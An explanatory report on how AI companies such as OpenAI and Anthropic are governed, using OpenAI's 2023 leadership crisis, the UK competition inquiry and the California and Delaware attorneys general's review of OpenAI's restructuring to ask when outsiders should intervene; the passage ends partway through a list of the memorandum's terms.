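# Should outsiders step in to protect an AI company's governance during a leadership dispute?

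## How AI companies are governed and how outsiders can step in

Private companies build most of the world's advanced AI systems. A company's governance arrangements are its rules on who appoints and removes the directors and chief executive, and on what purpose they must serve. Some leading AI developers have unusual arrangements. A charity controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the directors.

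The hardest test of these arrangements is a leadership dispute, an open contest over who runs a company or sits on its board. OpenAI had one in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back five days later. Governments, regulators, courts, investors, donors and rivals may try to influence the outcome. Any of them without a formal role in the company's governance is an outside party.

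### From shareholders to chief executive

Many American technology companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law sets the usual pattern for governing them. Under the *Directors and Officers* subchapter of the Delaware Code, a board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason, though they normally need one if directors serve staggered terms. The board usually chooses the chief executive and can dismiss them.

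Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, has kept removing directors separate from removing officers. In *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), it repeated the rule that directors cannot remove a fellow director, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. In 2015 it struck down a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers directly, because choosing officers is one of the board's most important functions, according to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*. Shareholders who want a different chief executive generally have to change the board first.

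Startup investors secure their place in this chain when they invest. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), venture capital firms normally ask for board seats and preferred shares with special rights, and together they often hold most of the votes. This gives them a formal say in hiring and firing senior managers. Microsoft had no such say at OpenAI in 2023. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion but held no board seat. OpenAI's largest investor was therefore an outside party as defined above.

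Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation or purpose they serve. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, care means informing oneself properly before deciding, and loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own. Delaware courts hold nonprofit directors to the same standards. The duty of loyalty is difficult to interpret when the organisation exists to benefit humanity and also has investors and staff.

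### What a charity, a benefit corporation or a trust changes

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and Delaware law gives their role to the nonprofit's members. At OpenAI's nonprofit, the directors are the members. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that these directors elect and remove one another. Nobody inside the organisation has authority over them.

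A nonprofit parent is a charity of this kind that controls a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. It does so through special voting rights. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation owned only 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Fried and Reiter think this matters little, since the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it chooses.

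A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires directors to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The duty is loose, because directors meet it with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve, and they owe no duty to the people whom the public purpose is meant to help. Directors may put the purpose ahead of profit, but becoming a PBC does not change who elects the board, so shareholders can still replace directors who do this.

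Because of that gap, critics of OpenAI's restructuring did not think public benefit corporation status was enough. Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep OpenAI's charitable mission legally enforceable, objected that the new company's directors would have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests. A company can close part of the gap in its own charter. OpenAI's charter now requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions.

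A special trust changes who elects the board. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes one version, in which a trust set up to serve a purpose holds a "golden share", a nominal share that can outvote all the others. This lets the trustees steer the company while owning almost none of its value. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works on a related principle, but a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss its trustees.

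Fan and Nguyen trace the governance structures at OpenAI and Anthropic to concerns about AI safety. OpenAI's structure also reflects its need for money. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, but found that these would not cover its plans. In 2019 it moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. It warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

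Fried and Reiter doubt that such designs work. They call people who can override investors and choose their own successors "self-appointed mission guardians", and object that these guardians answer to nobody. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to announce that the company would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever, the owner, lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed. In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever enabled the Israeli licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, against the directors' wishes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. Two companies are a small sample, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's had held for about twenty years before it broke down. Still,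 their argument gives reason to doubt that defending a company's arrangements always serves the purpose its founders wrote into them.

### Protective and overriding intervention

An outside intervention is protective if it aims to keep the company's governance arrangements working, whoever ends up in charge. It is overriding if it aims to secure a particular leader or decision when the body with the right to decide has chosen otherwise.

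Outsiders who urge a board to reconsider a decision can be either protecting the company's governance or overriding it. Suppose an AI company's bylaws give every director two days' notice of a vote to dismiss the chief executive, but four of the six directors meet without telling the other two and dismiss her. A state official who phones the chair is protecting the company's governance if he urges the board to call all six directors together, hear the chief executive's side and vote again, and promises that the state will accept the result. The company's main supplier of computing power is overriding that governance if it also urges the board to reconsider but threatens to cut off service on Friday unless she is reinstated, even if it sincerely believes that the board broke its own rules.

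When an outsider objects to how a board dismissed a leader, a useful test is whether they would be content if the board met properly and confirmed the dismissal. This is hard to judge from outside, because few people who want a particular leader back will admit that their concern for procedure is a pretext. Even a polite request may leave the board with little real choice if it comes from someone who controls the company's licences or money.

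### The routes open to outsiders

**Supervision of charities.** The attorney general, the chief law officer of a US state, supervises charities. In California, section 12598 of the Government Code gives the attorney general the main responsibility for making charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. (The section also covers "public benefit corporations", which in California are a kind of nonprofit, not the for-profit PBC.) Under section 12588, the attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and can demand documents and testimony under oath. Section 12591 adds the power to go to court, and bars courts from modifying or ending a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. These powers are broad, but using them takes time. OpenAI describes nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California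 and Delaware before its 2025 restructuring. Section 12596 allows ten years for a suit against a charity or its directors, which helps to recover misused assets but does little for a board that may collapse within days.

**Lawsuits.** A court can bind everyone in a dispute, but only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, sues. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders with at least 2% of a PBC's shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. OpenAI put the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, so a 2% holding was then worth roughly $10 billion. If a company lists its shares on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. This lower threshold could matter soon, since *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a public listing. Ordinary lawsuits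 are also slow. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in November 2024, and the case was still open when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. By then Magnum, the new owner, had introduced term limits and a new code of conduct, and every independent director had left the board.

**Emergency and national-security powers.** Only governments can use these powers. Many countries have laws that let ministers give orders to a company in an emergency, or review and block foreign ownership on security grounds. An emergency order can take effect immediately, before any court challenge. The Dutch government used such a power at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. Legislatures wrote these laws to secure supplies and protect the state, so keeping a company's governance intact is at most a side effect. Officials also have wide discretion to decide what security requires.

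Competition authorities can examine mergers and, in some cases, large investments that give one company influence over another. They can block a deal or attach conditions, usually after months of review, but they judge whether the deal harms competition, not whether a board has kept to its mission. Securities regulators police what companies with publicly traded shares tell investors. Disclosure doesn't settle who should lead a company, but it quickly produces a dated record. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia lost and regained its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. Its regulatory filings show that the board accepted his resignation on 11 November and voted to reinstate him on 22 November, as IBTimes UK reported in *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Privately held developers have to disclose much less to the public.

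Anyone who controls something the company needs can put informal pressure on it without a court's approval. Confino listed what OpenAI's investors could do in 2023 without a vote: lobby in private or in public, hold back future funding where their contracts allowed, and, in Microsoft's case, withhold the computing resources on which OpenAI ran. Employees can threaten to leave, and heads of government can phone the company. This is by far the fastest route. OpenAI's board gave way within five days, and Nvidia's directors reversed themselves five days after their chairman had ruled out Huang's return, with the White House pressing for his return. Foley & Lardner concluded from the OpenAI case that lawyers should not confuse legal control with actual power. But most of the people who can act within days have their own interests in the outcome, and the officials whose job is to protect a charity's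 purpose take months.

### The question

When people contest an AI company's leadership, should outsiders act to protect its governance arrangements, and how would that affect its independence? Independence here means that the people named in the company's own rules choose its leaders and don't need an outsider's consent.

There are risks both in stepping in and in staying out. Governance arrangements that outsiders never defend may fail when tested, because a board can have the full legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still lose to those who control the staff and the money. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that at most AI laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything", and they want someone outside to have the power to stop dangerous work. But if outsiders can enforce a company's arrangements, the company no longer fully controls them. An official who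 can require a board to follow its mission gains a say in what the mission means, and that official's successor may want something else from the company.

Three questions allow a comparison between disputes that otherwise have little in common:

1. What arrangement was at stake? A board's right to dismiss a chief executive calls for a different defence from a charity's control over a business, and in some disputes nobody threatened the arrangement at all.
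2. What power did the outsider have? It may have come from a statute, a contract or a court order, or from nothing more than the company's dependence on the person calling.
3. What did the company's independence look like afterwards? The evidence lies in who could appoint and remove the leaders once the dispute was over, whether any outsider had gained a lasting right to approve or forbid, and whether directors could still make a decision that the outsider disliked.

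## OpenAI in November 2023: investors and staff reverse the board

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a research centre in Washington; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, so a majority now needed four votes instead of five.

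The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting, as long as the majority agreed in writing. The directors had this power because they were also the nonprofit's members. The board could also dismiss the chief executive.

Investors, including Microsoft and venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, had no board seats or votes. Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit subsidiary and had made part of its investment as computing credits, according to The Decoder. In recorded testimony that a jury heard in 2026, McCauley said she had understood the nonprofit as "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported. She added that the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. By November 2023, she and three other directors no longer believed what Altman told them.

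### The five days

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever told Altman that the board wanted to speak to him at noon the next day. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed him on a video call, minutes before OpenAI announced the news. *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’*, a Financial Times account of the weekend published in The Irish Times, reports that they had warned only Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, because they wanted her to take over temporarily. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. OpenAI said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and gave no examples. The four directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company within hours. Three senior researchers had resigned by the end of the day.

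On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to staff that there had been no "malfeasance" and described the episode as a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Altman's supporters took this as a sign that he had done nothing seriously wrong. Microsoft and Thrive Capital, the two largest investors, led a campaign to bring him back. Vinod Khosla, another investor, said publicly that he would back any new company Altman started. The Verge, a technology news site, reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but they let the deadline for doing so pass.

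On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate. Fortune (2023) reported that Nadella was central to the talks between the executives, the investors and the board. Murati, Lightcap and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted new directors. Altman wanted the directors who had voted against him to leave and the board to clear him of wrongdoing. The board looked for someone else to run the company. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned the job down before Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, accepted late that night, becoming the company's third chief executive in three days. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

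After the dismissal, the directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in court in 2026. He testified that he was "not excited" about the proposal, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to negotiate. A merger might have given OpenAI's mission new defenders, since Amodei had left OpenAI and founded a company with a stated focus on safety. It would also have required several hundred unhappy employees to accept a competitor's management over a weekend.

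On Monday 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Nadella told Bloomberg that anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI would be welcome at Microsoft. He also said he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance, because "surprises are bad".

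Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an inquiry into his conduct. A week later OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

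### How people without votes won

OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's machines. This mattered because a board can spend cash however it decides, but computing credits are useful only while the supplier keeps the machines available. Microsoft is not known to have threatened to cut OpenAI off, and Nadella said throughout that he wanted the partnership to continue. He also reassured customers that Microsoft could manage whatever happened, saying of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them". Asked about the remark in court, he said he was trying to calm customers (The American Bazaar, 2026). But it also implied that Microsoft could withstand OpenAI falling apart, a claim OpenAI's directors could not make about themselves.

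A pending share sale gave the staff a financial interest in the result. Thrive, one of the investors campaigning for Altman's return, was about to lead a purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would let employees turn their shares into cash. The dismissal put this at risk, and the sale went ahead once Altman was back. The staff's near-unanimity is therefore weaker evidence about whether the dismissal was justified. The sale doesn't show that employees signed the letter for money, since many were loyal to Altman and Brockman, and the board had given them no reason to support the dismissal.

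Microsoft's job offer probably did the most to turn staff discontent into a threat the board had to take seriously. Mass resignations are normally hard to organise because each person has to find work and worries that colleagues will stay behind. Microsoft promised everyone a job with the same colleagues and the same chief executive. Its lawyers were already drawing up papers for a new company to house them on 18 November, the day after the dismissal (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella testified that employees were already planning to leave in large numbers, and that he did not want recruiters to hire them away or Altman's group to set up a separate company. Toner told the same court that the offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Fortune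 (2023) similarly wrote at the time that Nadella's job guarantee had forced the board to act.

The offer also reduced what the directors could achieve by holding firm. They had dismissed Altman to protect the mission, but if they refused to give way and the staff left, most of the same people would go on building the same systems at Microsoft, under Altman and without a charity overseeing them. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably conclude that giving way served it better.

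Investors and Altman's allies also discussed who would replace the directors. Investors drew up a list of candidates that reportedly included Taylor. Nadella, two other Microsoft executives and Altman discussed names in a text thread that became evidence in 2026. GeekWire reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, the group discussed 14 possible directors, Microsoft's side opposed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella called these contributions suggestions and testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

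Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one, which appears to be right. The directors followed their own succession rules and won some concessions: D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman lost their seats, and investors got no votes. But the directors chose under the threat that employees would leave en masse if they made the wrong choice, and the largest investor had discussed the candidates with Altman, whom they had just dismissed.

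### Why the board's legal power did not help

The directors could choose OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not stop staff from resigning. California, where OpenAI is based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so staff were free to move to Microsoft. The board still controlled OpenAI's name and technology, but Microsoft had a licence to much of that technology. A board can defy its investors if the staff stay, and it may survive losing staff if it has money and patient investors, but by Monday OpenAI's board had lost the support of both groups.

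The board made its position worse by not trying to build support for its decision inside or outside the company, and investors said they never heard a clear explanation. McCauley testified that she and other directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say, "There's been an evil coup." Even people who shared the board's concerns about Altman did not stand by its decision. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had talked about removing Altman "for a long time", but over the weekend Murati was trying to rehire him.

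The directors also faced legal pressure. According to Fortune (2023), a lawyer told Toner that the dismissal might bring down the company and that she would breach her fiduciary duties unless she resigned at once. Toner answered that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission. She had a legal point, since OpenAI's charter committed it to benefiting humanity, not to surviving as a business, but this argument had no chance of persuading 770 people whose jobs were at stake.

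### What officials could have done in five days

OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervised it. Neither they nor any other regulator is known to have intervened between 17 and 22 November. US competition and securities agencies asked questions only in the following months.

An attorney general would have struggled to find anything to forbid. The four directors had used a power that the bylaws gave them, and the employees and Microsoft were free to carry out their threats. A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two if a charity faces harm that money cannot repair, and an attorney general could have asked for one that stopped OpenAI from replacing its directors or transferring its technology before a hearing. But no order could have made employees come to work. If a court had frozen the board in place on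 Monday, they might only have left sooner.

A public letter from an attorney general to the directors would have been more useful. Sent on Saturday, it could have confirmed that their duty was to the charity's purpose, which would have answered the warning Toner received. The attorney general could also have asked all sides to leave Murati in charge for a month while someone independent examined the complaints, and promised to accept whatever the board then decided, including dismissing Altman again. Employees might have preferred waiting a month to changing jobs. This would have been a protective intervention in the sense used here, and it would not have required going to court.

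It is doubtful that this would have worked. The attorneys general knew as little on Saturday as everyone else, and they would have been asking hundreds of people to trust a process led by directors who refused to explain themselves. Altman and the investors had little reason to accept a delay while they were winning. The idea would also have required an attorney general's office that already knew OpenAI's bylaws and directors, and neither state is known to have had one then. Both attorneys general came to know the company well during its later restructuring.

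### What came out afterwards

The departing directors insisted on an independent inquiry into Altman's conduct, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which finished the inquiry in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board had acted too hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

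That phrase settles less than it seems to, though people have often used it to vindicate Altman. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it has lost confidence in them, even when no misconduct obliges it to, and the lawyers agreed that this board was entitled to do so. The review left it to the directors to judge whether OpenAI would have been better off under someone else.

OpenAI announced the inquiry's outcome together with Altman's return to the board and the appointment of three new directors. It published no written report, and a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that none existed. Altman told the magazine that new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved in the inquiry disputed this. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* repeated The New Yorker's finding that six people close to the inquiry thought its design limited transparency. The inquiry was the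 main thing the outgoing directors gained for the charity, but without a written report, outsiders cannot judge how well it was done.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker interviewed more than 100 people and gave the fullest account of the board's reasons. In autumn 2023 Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Brockman from internal messages and personnel documents. One memo listed "Lying" first in a pattern of behaviour by Altman.

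One of the allegations concerned safety checks. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI. If this is accurate, the chief executive gave the charity's directors false information on the kind of question they were there to oversee. This is also in tension with the review's conclusion that product safety did not motivate the dismissal. Both could be true if the directors cared less about those features than about whether they could rely on Altman's reports.

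Witnesses repeated much of this under oath in spring 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had prepared a document on Altman's conduct at the board's request. In an earlier deposition, he said it was 52 pages long. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported Murati's recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite" to another. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

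Most of these witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and two of them, Sutskever and Murati, had since left to found their own companies. But their accounts are consistent with one another and with documents Sutskever compiled before the dispute began, so it is now hard to argue that the board acted on a whim. It is hard to understand why the directors, who had dozens of pages of evidence, told employees almost nothing when the board most needed their support.

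One explanation for the reversal given at the trial was bad legal advice. Sutskever criticised the other directors for rushing, for their inexperience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". Specialists interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was a likelier cause. The later review supports them on the narrow legal question, because it found that the board had the right to do what it did. The directors' worst mistakes were in preparation. They had no lasting successor ready, gave the company's largest investor no time to react, and had no plan for explaining the decision to staff. If their lawyers advised them to keep their reasons private, the advice may have reduced the risk of a lawsuit from Altman, but it left them unable to defend their decision to staff and investors.

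### Did staff and investors correct a mistake?

Many people at the time supported the reversal, and their case is strong. The directors changed their choice of interim chief executive within three days and could not say what Altman had done. MacLellan (2023) wrote of a board "massively bungling a CEO's firing". Nadella told the court that he could not get a straight answer from the directors and called the affair "amateur city". OpenAI's employees, who knew the company best, rejected the decision almost unanimously, including the scientist who had assembled the case against Altman. If they had left, the charity would have controlled very little. Altman wrote on his return that the company had not lost a single employee or customer, so the reversal avoided damage that the dismissal had made likely.

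If the board's duty was to keep OpenAI strong enough to pursue its mission, outsiders and staff arguably did that job for it. The objection is to the remedy they sought. The flaws in the board's decision were procedural. It gave no notice or explanation and did not give Altman a hearing. Outsiders could have asked the board to suspend the decision, hear Altman and vote again. Instead, the investors and staff asked for Altman's reinstatement and the directors' resignations. A fair hearing that ended in a second dismissal would not have satisfied them, so by the test set out earlier they were overriding the board.

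The settlement also put things in the wrong order. Altman returned first, then most of the directors who had accused him left, and only then did lawyers examine the accusations, reporting to a board that he and Microsoft had helped to shape. An inquiry that started on 18 November, while Murati was still in charge, would have had a much better chance of affecting the result. It is unclear whether the staff would have waited for it, because the directors had lost most of the goodwill they needed by choosing to say nothing that Friday.

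The nonprofit's directors kept their formal powers to appoint one another and to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft's observer had no vote, and Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024. But the board's membership had changed, and its powers had become riskier for directors to use. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced. Any later director who considered dismissing Altman would also know that three of the four directors behind the previous attempt had lost their seats.

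### What former and current directors concluded

Toner and McCauley argued in *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves*, published in The Economist in May 2024, that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. They had joined the board cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure. They said that senior leaders had come to the board with grave concerns about Altman, and they counted his return to the board and the departure of safety staff as bad signs. They wanted governments to start building effective rules for AI, but warned that badly designed ones could burden small companies and stifle competition.

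Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They relied on WilmerHale's finding that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about safety or the pace of development. They said they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, and regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined.

Taylor and Summers's reply addresses whether Altman deserved to lose his job. Toner and McCauley made a larger claim, that a board like theirs could not enforce such a decision against people with billions of dollars at stake. That claim rests on what happened to the board, so it could be true even if Taylor and Summers are right about Altman. But the dispute is weaker evidence for it than Toner and McCauley suggested. Their board made mistakes that had nothing to do with profit, and it might have prevailed if it had prepared its staff,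 briefed Microsoft and published its reasons. A proper test of the claim would require investors to oppose a careful and well-explained dismissal, and OpenAI's was neither careful nor well explained.

Toner and McCauley's remedy, government regulation, also weighs against protecting boards. Rules on testing or releasing AI models apply whoever runs the company, so they would have given the public some protection even after Altman's opponents lost, though they would not have helped those opponents win. Someone who shares Toner and McCauley's pessimism about boards has good reason to prefer such rules to government efforts to keep particular boards in charge.

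### The UK competition inquiry

On 22 November, Fortune (2023) judged that Microsoft had gained influence from the dispute and had little to fear from competition regulators, since it had only a minority stake. On 8 December, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, citing recent changes in OpenAI's governance, some of which had involved Microsoft.

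Under the Enterprise Act 2002 a merger can take place without anyone buying a whole company. The law recognises three levels of control:

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect a company's policy in its market. A shareholding above 25% usually suggests it, but the CMA also looks at smaller stakes, board seats and other ties such as financial dependence.
- **De facto control** means that the investor in practice determines the company's policy, even without a majority of the votes.
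- **A controlling interest** normally means more than half of the votes.

Moving up from one level of control to the next counts as a new merger, which the CMA can review. The CMA normally has four months to open a full case once a merger is complete and public. Microsoft first invested in 2019, so any influence it gained then was probably too old to challenge. The remaining question was whether Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control, and its part in Altman's return was an obvious reason to ask.

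In March 2025, the CMA finally concluded that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger. It accepted that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but found that this had not increased to de facto control. It took into account changes in the relationship, including OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing power. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the decision was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

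De facto control, which the CMA was testing for, is a lasting ability to direct a company's policy. In November 2023 Microsoft helped to settle one question, who would lead OpenAI, alongside hundreds of employees and other investors who wanted the same result. In the following years OpenAI made deals with Microsoft's competitors, which it would have been less likely to do under Microsoft's control. Given the whole relationship, the CMA's conclusion was reasonable. But it means that an investor can help to bring back a chief executive, and veto candidates for the board that supervises him, without gaining what the merger rules count as a higher level of influence. The inquiry also took 15 months, which would have been too long to help the directors who lost their seats.

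Competition law might have applied if Microsoft had carried out its offer to hire OpenAI's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of another AI developer, Inflection, and licensed its models. That September the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, decided that this was a merger it could review, but cleared it. Hiring 700 people from OpenAI would have been a far larger transaction of the same kind. Microsoft got the outcome it wanted just by making the offer, so it never completed a deal that a regulator could review.

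## The California and Delaware attorneys general and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 the attorneys general of California and Delaware took no public part in the dispute over OpenAI's leadership. Two years later both had written commitments from OpenAI about who controls the company and who can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general negotiated these commitments during a corporate restructuring, but most would still apply in another leadership dispute.

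### Why two states could act

Delaware has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI is incorporated there, and Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings could therefore act on behalf of a group too large to represent itself.

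California has authority over OpenAI because the charity operates there. The state's charity law, whose main powers are described in the first section, also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

OpenAI never fully accepted California's authority. On 15 May 2025 its lawyers wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to answer a petition urging him to act against the company. A footnote in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) set aside three questions: how far his authority reached, whether California or Delaware law applied, and whether the internal affairs doctrine did. Under that doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs a company's relations with its own directors and members, but this would not by itself stop Bonta from suing. The lawyers wrote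 that there was no point in arguing about these questions while OpenAI was cooperating with both attorneys general. But OpenAI kept the option of raising them later, and in a dispute that lasts days, even a weak objection to an official's authority can use up valuable time.

OpenAI's lawyers did dispute what Bonta could do with his powers. The petitioners claimed that OpenAI had failed to protect charitable assets. The lawyers replied that the charity still held its main assets, which were its ownership interests in the for-profit business, and that it had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019. The petitioners also cited actions that officials took in the 1990s against nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies. OpenAI's lawyers answered that those cases relied on a statute about health facilities. They added that questions about OpenAI's tax exemption belonged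 to the Internal Revenue Service, as Bonta's office had written when it refused to let Elon Musk sue in the state's name. Bonta and OpenAI reached an agreement, so they never argued these points against each other in court.

### How OpenAI came to keep nonprofit control

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. OpenAI announced its plan that December. The first version would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

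OpenAI's lawyers said the company needed money but could not offer investors ordinary shares. Many potential investors had declined for this reason, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on the company changing its structure soon. Competitors did not have this problem. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 to support its AI work.

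On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the plan. They also asked him to have the charity's assets valued and then distributed to charities independent of OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" of the company's mission in a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit.

OpenAI gave way on 5 May and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, though it would still turn the business into a public benefit corporation. Ten days later its lawyers told Bonta that the petition rested on "factual misconceptions", because nobody was proposing to end nonprofit control. That was true by then, but the December plan still stood when the petitioners wrote in April.

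OpenAI attributed the change to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, while Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The officials probably mattered more than the petitioners, because they could sue to stop the restructuring. Delay also favored them. OpenAI's investors wanted the new structure quickly, so a long lawsuit would have hurt the company even if it had eventually won. The attorneys general would not have this advantage in a leadership dispute, because the company isn't asking them for anything and delay may harm the board they want to protect.

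The reviews went on for almost six more months. Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to check whether the nonprofit was getting fair treatment. On 28 October 2025 she announced that she would not object to the restructuring, and Bonta announced his own agreement the same day. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations".

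### What the California agreement requires

The terms appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between Bonta and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The for-profit company, OpenAI Group, is not a party, so the memorandum works mainly by committing the Foundation to keep and use its control of the company.

The Foundation can appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors as long as it holds its special Class N shares. The memorandum describes the power to appoint as "sole" but not the power to remove, which fits other shareholders' limited right to remove some directors. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, so it can end nonprofit control itself, although it would have to notify the attorney general first.

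OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it:

- changes its corporate governance guidelines;
- changes the article of its charter that states its mission;
- agrees to a sale of the company or of its material assets as a whole;
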